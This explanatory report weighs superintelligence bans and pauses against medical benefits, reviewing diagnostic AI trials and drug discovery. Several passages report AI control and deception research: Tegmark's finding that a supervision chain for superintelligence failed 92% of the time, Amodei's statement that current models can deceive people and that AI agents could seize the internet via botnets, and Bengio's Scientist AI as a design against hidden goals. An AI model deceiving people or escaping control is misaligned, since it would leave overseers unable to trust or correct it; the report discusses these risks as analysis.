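Max Tegmark gave two examples of assessing whether a technology is safe before anyone builds it. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. He and three students also studied a popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which people supervise it through a chain of progressively stronger AI systems. In their most optimistic scenario, the plan failed 92% of the time. Both examples show that some safety research is possible under a ban. But nuclear engineers understand the physics and learned from earlier reactors, and Tegmark's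 calculation gives a reason to distrust one plan. Confirming on paper that a plan works would be much harder. Ball's objection therefore has some merit, though it applies only to a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe and that allows no experiments on systems close to it.

In 2024 Ball opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, because he doubted that the next models would help anyone make biological weapons. OpenAI then released o1, a model that reasons through problems before answering, and its performance in biology and other sciences changed his mind. He later supported a narrower law, SB 53. As he would predict, he learned something from a real system that he had not learned from argument. But he learned it after the release, which would be too late for a system that nobody could control.

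A narrower ban would avoid some of these losses. Miotti says that ControlAI's draft for the US Congress would prohibit superintelligence without pausing other AI development. Whether that would protect GPT-7, the useful scientist Ball describes, depends on whether a regulator thinks it could overpower a government.

For disabled people, the risk to useful systems is probably the most important part of the case against a ban, although Castro's statement and Altman's post don't mention them. When a general-purpose model makes fewer mistakes, a blind person who uses it to read medicine labels benefits immediately, without a clinical trial. A pause would leave that person with today's mistakes for longer. Amodei also forecasts treatments for conditions that some disabled people live with, and he hopes these will include some intellectual disabilities. Those treatments would help some people,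 but not every disabled person wants them, and they wouldn't help someone who needs to read a label now.

### Patients who are ill now

The day after the November 2026 midterms, Yassamin Ansari called on X for a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI. One user replied that he had terminal stage 4 lung cancer and asked her to reconsider because AI-powered medical research could save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The article doesn't confirm his diagnosis, but his argument doesn't depend on it, since cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year.

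Company executives use a harsher version of the same argument. As the Center for Humane Technology summarises it, if superintelligence can cure cancer, then anyone who slows it down is letting people die.

The man's appeal, as Tom's Hardware reports it, was about medical research that uses AI, and he did not say he needed superintelligence. Stage 4 lung cancer often kills within a year or two, although newer drugs have given some patients much longer. Amodei's forecast of medical progress covers the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, and he thinks even a very effective drug would need about a year to get through development and trials. To save this man, superintelligence would have to appear almost at once and produce a working drug on its first attempt. He has a better chance with a treatment already in trials, which a ban on superintelligence would not stop. Ansari's pause could affect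 him if the researchers need a better general-purpose model in the next few months, which is possible but unlikely to decide whether he lives.

People with more time have a stronger claim. A 55-year-old with a family history of Alzheimer's disease could gain a great deal if prevention arrived in 15 years instead of 40. Amodei warns that the damage may be very hard to reverse once the disease has set in, so for that person a long delay could be as bad as never getting the treatment.

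Not everyone in that position wants to hurry. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist, carries a mutation that gives her a one in four risk of breast cancer by age 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45, and Pierson had her ovaries removed at 35 to reduce her own risk of cancer. She has about as much to gain from Amodei's forecast as anyone, and she is young enough to see it come true. In her Atlantic article *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she writes that this would be "a fabulous time in my life" for a superintelligent AI to cure cancer. She hopes for delays anyway, and even hoped that GPT-6 would be a disappointment.

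Some patients also doubt the AI they already have. In Culpium's *AI Isn't the Doctor You Need in a Cancer Crisis*, a writer whose cancer had spread by the time of diagnosis is sceptical of turning to chatbots for care. That is an objection to relying on today's general-purpose models as doctors, and someone who holds it could still want AI to find new drugs.

Some doctors have begun to organise to call for caution about AI. Physicians for AI Safety, which started in September 2026, wants governments to treat severe harm from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Deaton (2026), in *Physicians For AI Safety*. Richard Armitage, a British GP who co-founded the group, describes advanced AI as a threat to health. The group's one-sentence statement doesn't call for a ban, and doctors don't necessarily speak for their patients. Patient organisations lobby hard over drug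 approvals but seem to have said little about superintelligence, so both sides quote individuals instead.

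## Positions in between: pauses, capability ceilings and AI that does not act

Physicians for AI Safety wants caution but has not asked for a ban, and several people with more detailed plans are also between the two camps. They mostly agree that today's general-purpose models are worth keeping and that superintelligence is a separate step, which people can refuse without giving up what they already use. Even the sponsors of the American ban say this. Representative Greg Casar said "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" when he and Sanders unveiled their bill, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

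It may be hard to tell when anyone is taking that step. AI already beats nearly everyone at some tasks and lags at others, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says there may be no definite "AGI moment", only risks that increase steadily as dangerous abilities improve. If that is right, people who want to stop short of superintelligence have to choose a stopping point, and the plans below differ on where it should be.

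### A pause instead of a permanent ban

Gary Marcus, who thinks beating cancer will take deeper forms of AI than today's, opposed the Sanders and Casar bill on the day they announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad and says it would leave the United States behind. He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure AI against people, a difficulty that could let authoritarians game the rules. He would rather the sponsors focused more on the harm AI does now.

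The sponsors have since narrowed their definition of superintelligence, but the ban is still permanent and limited to one country, so most of his objections still apply.

Marcus would accept a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until people have better ideas about regulation and about alignment, which means getting AI to do what its makers intend. He also wants a federal AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023. The bill includes both, so he mainly objects to its permanent ban. If he is right about cancer, and if the AI needed to cure it turns out to be superhuman, a permanent ban would deny patients a cure that a pause would delay.

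But a pause can last longer than intended. The bill's pause on advanced AI would not end until the new department was fully staffed, according to Scripps News. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty, and patients would wait longer for better models. An expiry date that Congress had to vote to extend would avoid this, though AI developers could wait for the date to pass.

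### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, who forecast a century of medical progress in a decade, now wants AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons. AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

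He hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic has committed to the outside evaluators, the only part of the plan a company can carry out alone.

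Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone, and researchers had nothing useful to study. Today's models can act coherently and deceive people. Amodei's plan partly answers Dean Ball's complaint that a ban would stop researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it, because they would keep experimenting on strong models. They would also keep taking the risks of those experiments.

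Amodei still believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If the slowdown delayed everything by a year or two, the cures would arrive in 6 to 12 years. He knows the harm such a delay can do, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The delay might also be smaller than it sounds. If METR is right that Anthropic's models have lately been improving about twice as fast as before, halving that rate would only bring back the earlier pace. Disabled people who use general-purpose models would still get better ones, somewhat later and perhaps with fewer faults.

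In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He suggests legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Dario Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, his objection is to pausing alone, and a treaty could resolve it. If he would not, he must think the benefits are too valuable to postpone or the danger is small enough to manage. The blogger complains that Amodei asserts both claims without arguing for them. Amodei also has a financial reason to prefer slowing down to stopping, because Anthropic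 is preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* points out.

### A ceiling near today's level

Anthony Aguirre, whose Gate would cap AI mainly by limiting computing, has also proposed a limit based on what systems can do. Marcus quotes the wording and suggests that Sanders and Casar borrow it. Developers could keep making narrow tools, and broader ones "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, cyber and autonomous capabilities. Before building anything with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to convince a capable independent authority that people could control it. Marcus prefers this to a ban that only Congress could undo, because it gives companies a standard and a reason to meet it.

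None of the three restricted abilities is medical. A company could make a model better at reading X-rays or describing photographs, as long as the model did not also get much better at programming or hacking. That may be difficult, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together. The wording is also stricter than a ceiling at today's level, since a developer might need approval to replace one of today's best models with an equally capable one. But the restriction applies to development, so hospitals and disabled people could presumably keep using the models they have.

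They could also get more out of those models by giving them better information and checking their answers. A hospital can supply the patient's record and the current treatment guideline, so the model does not have to rely on what it learned a year earlier. Ordinary software can check its dose calculations. An app for blind people can ask for another photograph when the first is blurred.

Better prompting, which means changing the instructions and examples a model receives, can help a good deal. In 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, their program showed GPT-4 similar questions with worked answers, then asked the question several times with the options in a different order and took the most common answer. GPT-4's score rose from about 82% to about 90% without any change to the model, and was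 higher than that of a Google model fine-tuned for medicine.

In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. This gives stronger evidence about patients than exam scores do. The program ran in the software where clinicians write their notes, checking each decision and showing a green, yellow or red signal. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians often left red warnings unresolved at first, and the program made much more difference once managers coached them to use it. The study didn't find that patients were significantly more likely to recover, and OpenAI helped to run it. Still, the improvement came from using an existing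 model better, which a capability ceiling would allow.

These gains have limits. About a year after the GPT-4 experiment, Nori's team tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, and it scored about 96% without any of the elaborate prompting. That cut the remaining errors by more than half, an improvement that a ceiling at GPT-4's level would have prevented. With a fixed model, gains would come quickly at first, as hospitals and app makers learned to use it well, and then get smaller. The blind user's app can prompt the user for a clearer photograph, but that won't help if the model persistently misreads the label.

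### AI that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Statement, would allow AI to become much more capable as long as it doesn't act. Bengio and colleagues say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals (a chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing) and "affordances", the range of things it can do in the world. The system they propose, called Scientist AI, would be highly intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals. It would estimate how likely different outcomes are without preferring any of them.

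Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It would combine the theories like this:

P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The last term is the weight of each theory, which depends on how well the theory predicts the data and how simple it is. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight, so a theory ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The researchers hope this will also discourage hidden goals, because a theory that included an agent's goals would be longer and predict no better.

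Suppose an arthritis drug works for only some patients, and the system assigns equal probability to two explanations, a gene variant or a type of gut bacteria. Doctors could give the drug to patients who have the variant but lack the bacteria. If the gene theory predicts a 90% chance that the group improves and the bacteria theory predicts 10%, an improvement would raise the probability of the gene theory from 50% to 90%. The uncertainty would fall from 1 bit, as in a fair coin toss, to about 0.47 bits. An experiment for which both theories predict the same result would not help doctors tell which is right.

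Scientist AI would look for informative experiments. Developers would train an experiment generator on simulated results. They would assume that one theory is true, predict the outcome of a possible experiment and estimate how much it would reduce the uncertainty. People would then run or simulate the best candidates, add the results to the data and repeat the cycle. Another copy of Scientist AI would screen out dangerous experiments.

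Most scientific investigations concern one field, so the researchers think narrow versions of Scientist AI might be enough "for now". They also think a more powerful general version could help train the narrow ones. They cite AlphaFold as evidence that science can progress without AI agents. It is good evidence for that, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would work, because AlphaFold doesn't invent theories or choose experiments.

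Bengio's group wants to fine-tune existing models in the short term to judge whether another AI's actions are dangerous, and later to train a Scientist AI from scratch. According to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), Bengio now leads the research at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose chief executive still speaks of hoping to create a safe model. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous goals of its own. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems that act, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. This is progress on safety, but it doesn't yet show that Scientist AI could find a drug. Critics also doubt that Scientist AI will arrive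 in time, because frontier models are improving quickly and cost a great deal to match.

A more basic objection is that research needs systems that run experiments. Some laboratories now connect AI to automated equipment, so that it can form a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, study the result and start again. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, describes the potential for "massive acceleration" from such systems, but only the "early shoots" of it. Spending an afternoon approving a six-month experiment in mice hardly delays it, but waiting for a person after each test would waste most of the capacity of a robot that can run thousands of small tests a day. People could instead approve tests in large batches, and ordinary software could control the robot.

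But the more of this loop people automate, the closer they come to building an agent. Bengio and colleagues admit that anyone could turn Scientist AI into one by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. LawZero would leave actions to separate code that people can inspect, with a safety check on the system's answers. It is also already researching versions that act. So the medical value of the proposal depends partly on how many steps the system could take before a person had to approve the next one. Amodei's forecast assumes an AI that does a biologist's whole job, and an AI that only advises would probably achieve less.

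A ban could also stop Scientist AI by accident. Because the Statement's definition leaves out autonomy, a Scientist AI that eventually outperformed everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks would count as superintelligence even if it never acted. To allow Bengio's approach, a ban would have to distinguish understanding from acting, or exempt the system once scientists agreed it was safe.

Scientist AI would help some disabled people more than others. A blind person who can't check the dose on a medicine label could benefit greatly from a system that gives honest probabilities, such as a 60% chance that it has read the dose correctly. A person who can't use their hands may need AI to fill in a form, book an appointment or operate a computer, and Scientist AI alone would do none of these. That person would still need an AI agent, which Scientist AI could supervise under the Bengio group's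 proposal.

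## Diagnosis: specialised readers of scans against general models

Scientist AI is still a proposal, but doctors already use AI to help diagnose patients. Some use specialised software that reads one kind of scan, and others use the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Any estimate of what patients would lose under a ban depends partly on what researchers have measured for each kind of AI. They might mark its answers on test cases, check whether clinicians make better decisions with its help, or follow patients to see whether their health improves. An AI can do well on test cases without improving anyone's health.

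### How software reads a mammogram

Most women who go for breast screening don't have cancer, so radiologists spend much of their time looking at normal X-rays. Many programmes have two radiologists read each scan independently, because one can miss a tumour. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes programmes that are short of radiologists, who read hundreds of images a week.

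Transpara, the software in the best trial so far, is a convolutional neural network, a kind of program that suits images. It passes small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture, and each filter responds strongly wherever a certain pattern appears. The first filters pick out simple features such as edges and bright specks. Later filters combine those features, so one might respond to a cluster of specks, which can be calcium deposits from an early cancer. The network then turns these responses into a score.

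The network learns its filters from a large number of old mammograms whose outcomes the developers already know, because each woman either had a biopsy or stayed free of cancer. The training program compares the network's scores with these outcomes, adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developers then test the network on scans that weren't used in training. This method needs a fixed question and a reliable answer for every example, which mammography provides.

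Someone still has to decide which scores count as suspicious. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom screening identifies. It also lowers specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, so screening calls back more healthy women. Few of the women screened have cancer, so even a small fall in specificity matters. At a specificity of 98.5%, screening 1,000 women gives about 15 false alarms and finds only five or six cancers.

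AI was more accurate overall than radiologists at reading prepared sets of mammograms, according to *ESR Essentials*, a guide from the European Society of Breast Imaging. But when researchers compared AI with the readings radiologists had originally made in ordinary screening, the AI did about as well as the radiologists. Prepared sets usually contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and doctors may read differently when no patient depends on the answer.

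### The Swedish trial

Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women who had come for routine screening to AI-supported or standard reading in a trial called MASAI, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, so a doctor still read every scan. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial.

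In the first analysis, of 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. That difference could have been chance, so the researchers claimed only that detection had not fallen, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, reports clearer results from a later analysis. The AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and the standard group 5.0, with no significant rise in false alarms, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower.

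Finding more cancers isn't always good for women, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have made anyone ill, and treating them does harm for no benefit. So the researchers also counted interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, define these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They include tumours that radiologists overlooked and tumours that grew quickly after a normal scan.

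The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. That is 12% fewer, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was worse by more than a set margin, and it was not. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that the AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, which overstates the evidence. There is firmer evidence that sensitivity improved, from 73.8% to 80.5%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

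With about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists using the software found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer women developed an interval cancer. Most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early may have saved lives, but others might never have caused harm. Most of the extra tumours were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit. Only a much longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

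MASAI is still the strongest evidence for any diagnostic AI discussed here, because the researchers recorded what happened to women after screening. The AI also saved radiologists' time without detectable harm to patients. It only reads one kind of image, so no proposed ban on superintelligence would cover it.

### The devices on the American list

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI medical devices that companies may sell. After its update of 4 September 2026, radiology accounted for 76% of the 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide. The shares of cardiology and neurology are growing, according to MedTech Dive. One device on the list, LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without an eye specialist looking at them.

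FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 entries in July 2025, so the list had grown by nearly 30% in a little over a year. Most of these products do one job on one kind of data, as Transpara does.

The number of devices is a poor measure of how much they help patients, though. By the blog's count, 96% of them reached the market by a route called 510(k). A company that uses it has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which usually doesn't require a new trial in patients. Many hospitals may therefore be using software that has never been through a trial like MASAI.

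The FDA has not settled how to handle general-purpose models. It announced a discussion paper seeking advice on how to assess devices that use generative AI before they go on sale and how to monitor them afterwards. Some products are already hard to classify as specialised or general. Aidoc, an Israeli company, built its CARE model to recognise many different findings on scans, so it is broader than a mammogram reader and much narrower than a chatbot.

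### Open-ended diagnosis

Breast screening looks for one disease, chosen in advance. But a woman who tells her doctor that she is always tired could be anaemic, depressed or pregnant, or she could have an underactive thyroid or cancer. The doctor has to decide what to ask her and which tests to order. A clinic could buy a separate program for each disease, but someone would still have to know which one to run.

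Before the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health tested GPT-4o, it tried a narrower approach that used no AI. In 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees for some common conditions to its record system, to remind clinicians what the national guidelines recommended. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year the reminders, along with other efforts to improve care, raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed the guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But clinicians still missed things when they took a patient's history, made a diagnosis or managed an illness, because the rules could not cover the variety of patients they saw. Penda then turned to a general-purpose model, which it gave written instructions and local guidelines but no extra medical training.

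Microsoft has the most striking result for general models in open-ended diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The player, a doctor or an AI, started with two or three sentences about the patient and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate model held the full case file and revealed only what the player asked for. If the player ordered a test that the real doctors hadn't done, this model made up a plausible result, so that a missing answer wouldn't be a clue. The researchers also added up what the tests would have cost.

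Their program, MAI-DxO, is a set of instructions that has an existing model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks the tests that would best tell them apart, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks for mistakes. In one case, the patient was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, it considered from the start that the patient might have been exposed to a poison in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and got the diagnosis right at a cost of $795.

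Using o3, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80% of the cases at about $2,400 each. A more expensive version that ran several panels reached 85.5%. Twenty-one British and American doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, correctly diagnosed an average of 20% of the most recent 56 cases and spent $2,963 on each.

Those doctors were generalists, and the journal chooses cases because they are hard. The researchers also barred the doctors from using search engines, partly so that they couldn't look up the answers, whereas a real doctor who was stuck would consult a colleague or refer the patient. The 20% is therefore a poor guide to how often doctors are right. None of the 304 patients was healthy. A program that always suggests something rare would do well in this exercise, but in an ordinary doctor's surgery it could send many people for tests they don't need. Nori and colleagues acknowledge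 that they could not measure false alarms, and they say their result on test cases does not yet show that the program would help in a clinic.

It is still good evidence that breadth matters. Nori and colleagues argue that medicine is too big for one person to master, so doctors divide it between generalists and specialists, but a general model can cover both. A specialised image reader could not have started on the hand sanitiser case, because the clue was in the patient's circumstances and nobody had yet ordered a test.

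### General models with real patients

Google has tested its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, first with actors and then with patients. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), AMIE and primary care doctors each questioned actors playing patients in 149 scenarios. AMIE did about as well as the doctors, and better in some respects, but everyone used text chat, which suits a chatbot and was unfamiliar to the doctors.

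*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients of a Boston clinic who talked to AMIE in the days before an urgent care appointment, between April and November 2025. The clinic's doctors received the transcripts. Google had optimised the first AMIE for medical conversation, but the version in this study ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models with no medical fine-tuning. This is one of several signs that general models are overtaking specialised ones on medical text.

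A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, other doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the records. AMIE's first seven suggestions had included it for 90% of the 98 patients who could be followed up, and its first suggestion had been correct for 56%. Doctors who didn't know which work was AMIE's rated its lists of possible diagnoses about as highly as the clinic's, but found the clinic's treatment plans more practical and better value.

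The comparison doesn't clearly favour either side. The clinic's doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnoses, so some of their good answers may have come from AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE was scored against a doctor's best judgement. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental illness, and patients needed a computer and good enough English. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the conversations improved anyone's health. It does give some evidence that they affected doctors' decisions. In 57% of the cases where doctors had read the transcript and filled in a survey, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

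Penda's experience gives a better idea of what happens to patients. In Penda's first study, clinicians who had the AI made fewer errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI had helped run that study, so an independent test was especially useful. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran one between April and July 2025 and published it in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 of Penda's clinicians to use the program and 51 to work without it, across 16 clinics and 9,691 patients. Three of the researchers work for Penda.

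Experts who reviewed a sample of 2,000 visits again preferred the notes of clinicians with the AI, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Once the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. This result is consistent with a modest benefit but doesn't demonstrate one. So few patients got worse in either group that only a much larger trial could have detected a small improvement. The program cost about four cents a patient, so even a small improvement would be worth the price.

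Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* quotes a clinician named Njeri, who said the program made her refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. A trial that counts failures over 14 days could easily miss the benefit of that referral. But the program did not help clinicians find more high blood pressure, one of the most common conditions whose harm appears years later. They newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of patients assessed with the AI and 5.5% of those assessed without it.

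### Better notes or better care

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) raise a harder question about Penda's results in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The health workers saw patients and wrote a plan for each one, which they could revise after a general-purpose model commented on it. A doctor then independently examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards judged both versions of the plan without knowing which one the AI had influenced.

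The health workers liked the advice, and they changed their diagnosis for 41% of patients and their prescriptions for 54%. Academic doctors who only read the notes thought the revised plans were better, as Penda's reviewers had, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the AI's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They didn't detect significantly more of the people who had these conditions.

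An AI can make notes more complete and plans more consistent without making them more correct for the patient in the room. If the health worker never recorded a symptom, neither the AI nor someone who reads only the notes can see it. This doesn't rule out that Penda's clinicians made fewer mistakes, because the clinics, staff and programs were different. But better notes are weak evidence of better health, and most of the positive findings about general models in clinics are about notes.

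Members of the public may get even less from a chatbot than clinicians do. Researchers led by the University of Oxford wrote ten medical scenarios with doctors and ran a randomised trial in which people used chatbots to decide what to do. The chatbots did not help them make better decisions than other methods did, such as an ordinary internet search, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) says the chatbots tended to give inaccurate and inconsistent information.

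The participants judged invented cases, so the trial measured their decisions and not their health. Doing no better than a search engine is also disappointing but not disastrous. But people who can't easily see a doctor have the most to gain from a general model, and they would have to use it much as the Oxford volunteers did.

### Whether better models would help

Specialised software for reading mammograms may not have much room left to improve. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the same mammogram software. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The older version gave its highest score to 45.0% of those and the newer one to 44.5%. Several companies' programs also have almost the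 same overall accuracy. Given one scan with cancer and one without, each would give the scan with cancer the higher score about 92% or 93% of the time. The researchers suggest that this may be close to the most that such software can achieve alone.

One reason is that some cancers don't show on the scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women who had developed interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Even knowing that cancer had followed, they could see nothing wrong in 69% of the scans. Software may still pick up signs that people can't, since it gives its highest score to nearly half of interval cancers. A more intelligent reader would not help with tumours that left no trace on the X-ray. Women with those tumours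 need a different kind of scan or more frequent screening.

Better models did help with Microsoft's hard cases. With the same simple instructions, GPT-4o solved 49% and o3 solved 79%. A cap on capability at GPT-4o's level would have prevented that improvement. The panel of imaginary doctors would have recovered part of it, since it raised the accuracy of various companies' models by an average of 11 percentage points. People with rare or puzzling illnesses have an interest in progress beyond today's models, which a pause would delay. Both GPT-4o and o3 are ordinary chatbot models that are now well behind the best.

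In everyday clinics, the first limits on AI's usefulness were its speed and whether clinicians acted on its advice. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, since clinicians wouldn't wait for a slower model that reasoned better. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, which sells such models, wrote in 2025 that the most critical bottleneck was no longer better models but putting them to use. In the randomised trial, experts judged 92% of a sample of the AI's most serious warnings to be safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of those cases.

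In Kano the advice itself was the problem. The AI made nearly four recommendations per patient, and following them was about as likely to move the health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's as towards them. A better model might have done better, but when the researchers gave the AI the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

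All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so none shows what the best current models would do for patients. They also can't rule out that a far more capable system would do much better, because nobody has one to test. The obstacles they have found so far are missing symptoms, unhelpful pictures, poor advice and clinicians who ignored good advice. A superintelligent adviser in Kano would still have been working from a health worker's incomplete notes unless it could question the patient directly, as AMIE already does.

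## Drug discovery: specialised models against general research systems

A drug company usually begins by choosing a target, often a protein that does harm in a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that attaches to the protein and changes what it does. They adjust the molecule until it is potent, lasts long enough in the body and has little effect on other proteins, and they test it in cells and animals before anyone gives it to a person. Specialised AI now helps with all of these steps. General research systems, in which the models behind chatbots work as agents, have so far helped mostly with choosing targets, because that involves a lot of reading.

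The drug rentosertib is a good example of the specialised route because its developers used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine, which makes drug-discovery software and uses it to develop its own drugs, created rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow IPF but don't reverse it.

### Choosing a target

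PandaOmics, Insilico's program for finding drug targets, learned from the genetic and metabolic data of people with lung fibrosis, and from scientific reports and clinical trial results. According to the review *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, the developers gave it data up to a certain date and trained it to predict promising targets from there. They also narrowed the search themselves, to targets that were new enough to patent, that a small molecule could block, and that were kinases, a type of protein that switches other proteins on or off. They chose a kinase called TNIK from the resulting shortlist.

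Zuojun Xu, the doctor who leads the drug's largest trial, says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). But *AI Meets IPF*, an article by the drug's developers, says that researchers had long investigated the protein. So the AI's contribution was to connect a known protein with a disease.

PandaOmics is narrow AI because it does one job, but it reads text and relies partly on transformers, the type of neural network inside every major chatbot. Narrow AI and chatbots share a good deal of technology even when their uses are far apart.

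### What AlphaFold predicts

Chemists who know the shape of a target protein can design a molecule to fit it. AlphaFold learned to predict these shapes mainly from structures that laboratories had measured over about 50 years. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. AlphaFold uses many such clues to predict the position of every atom, and it gives a confidence score for each part of the structure.

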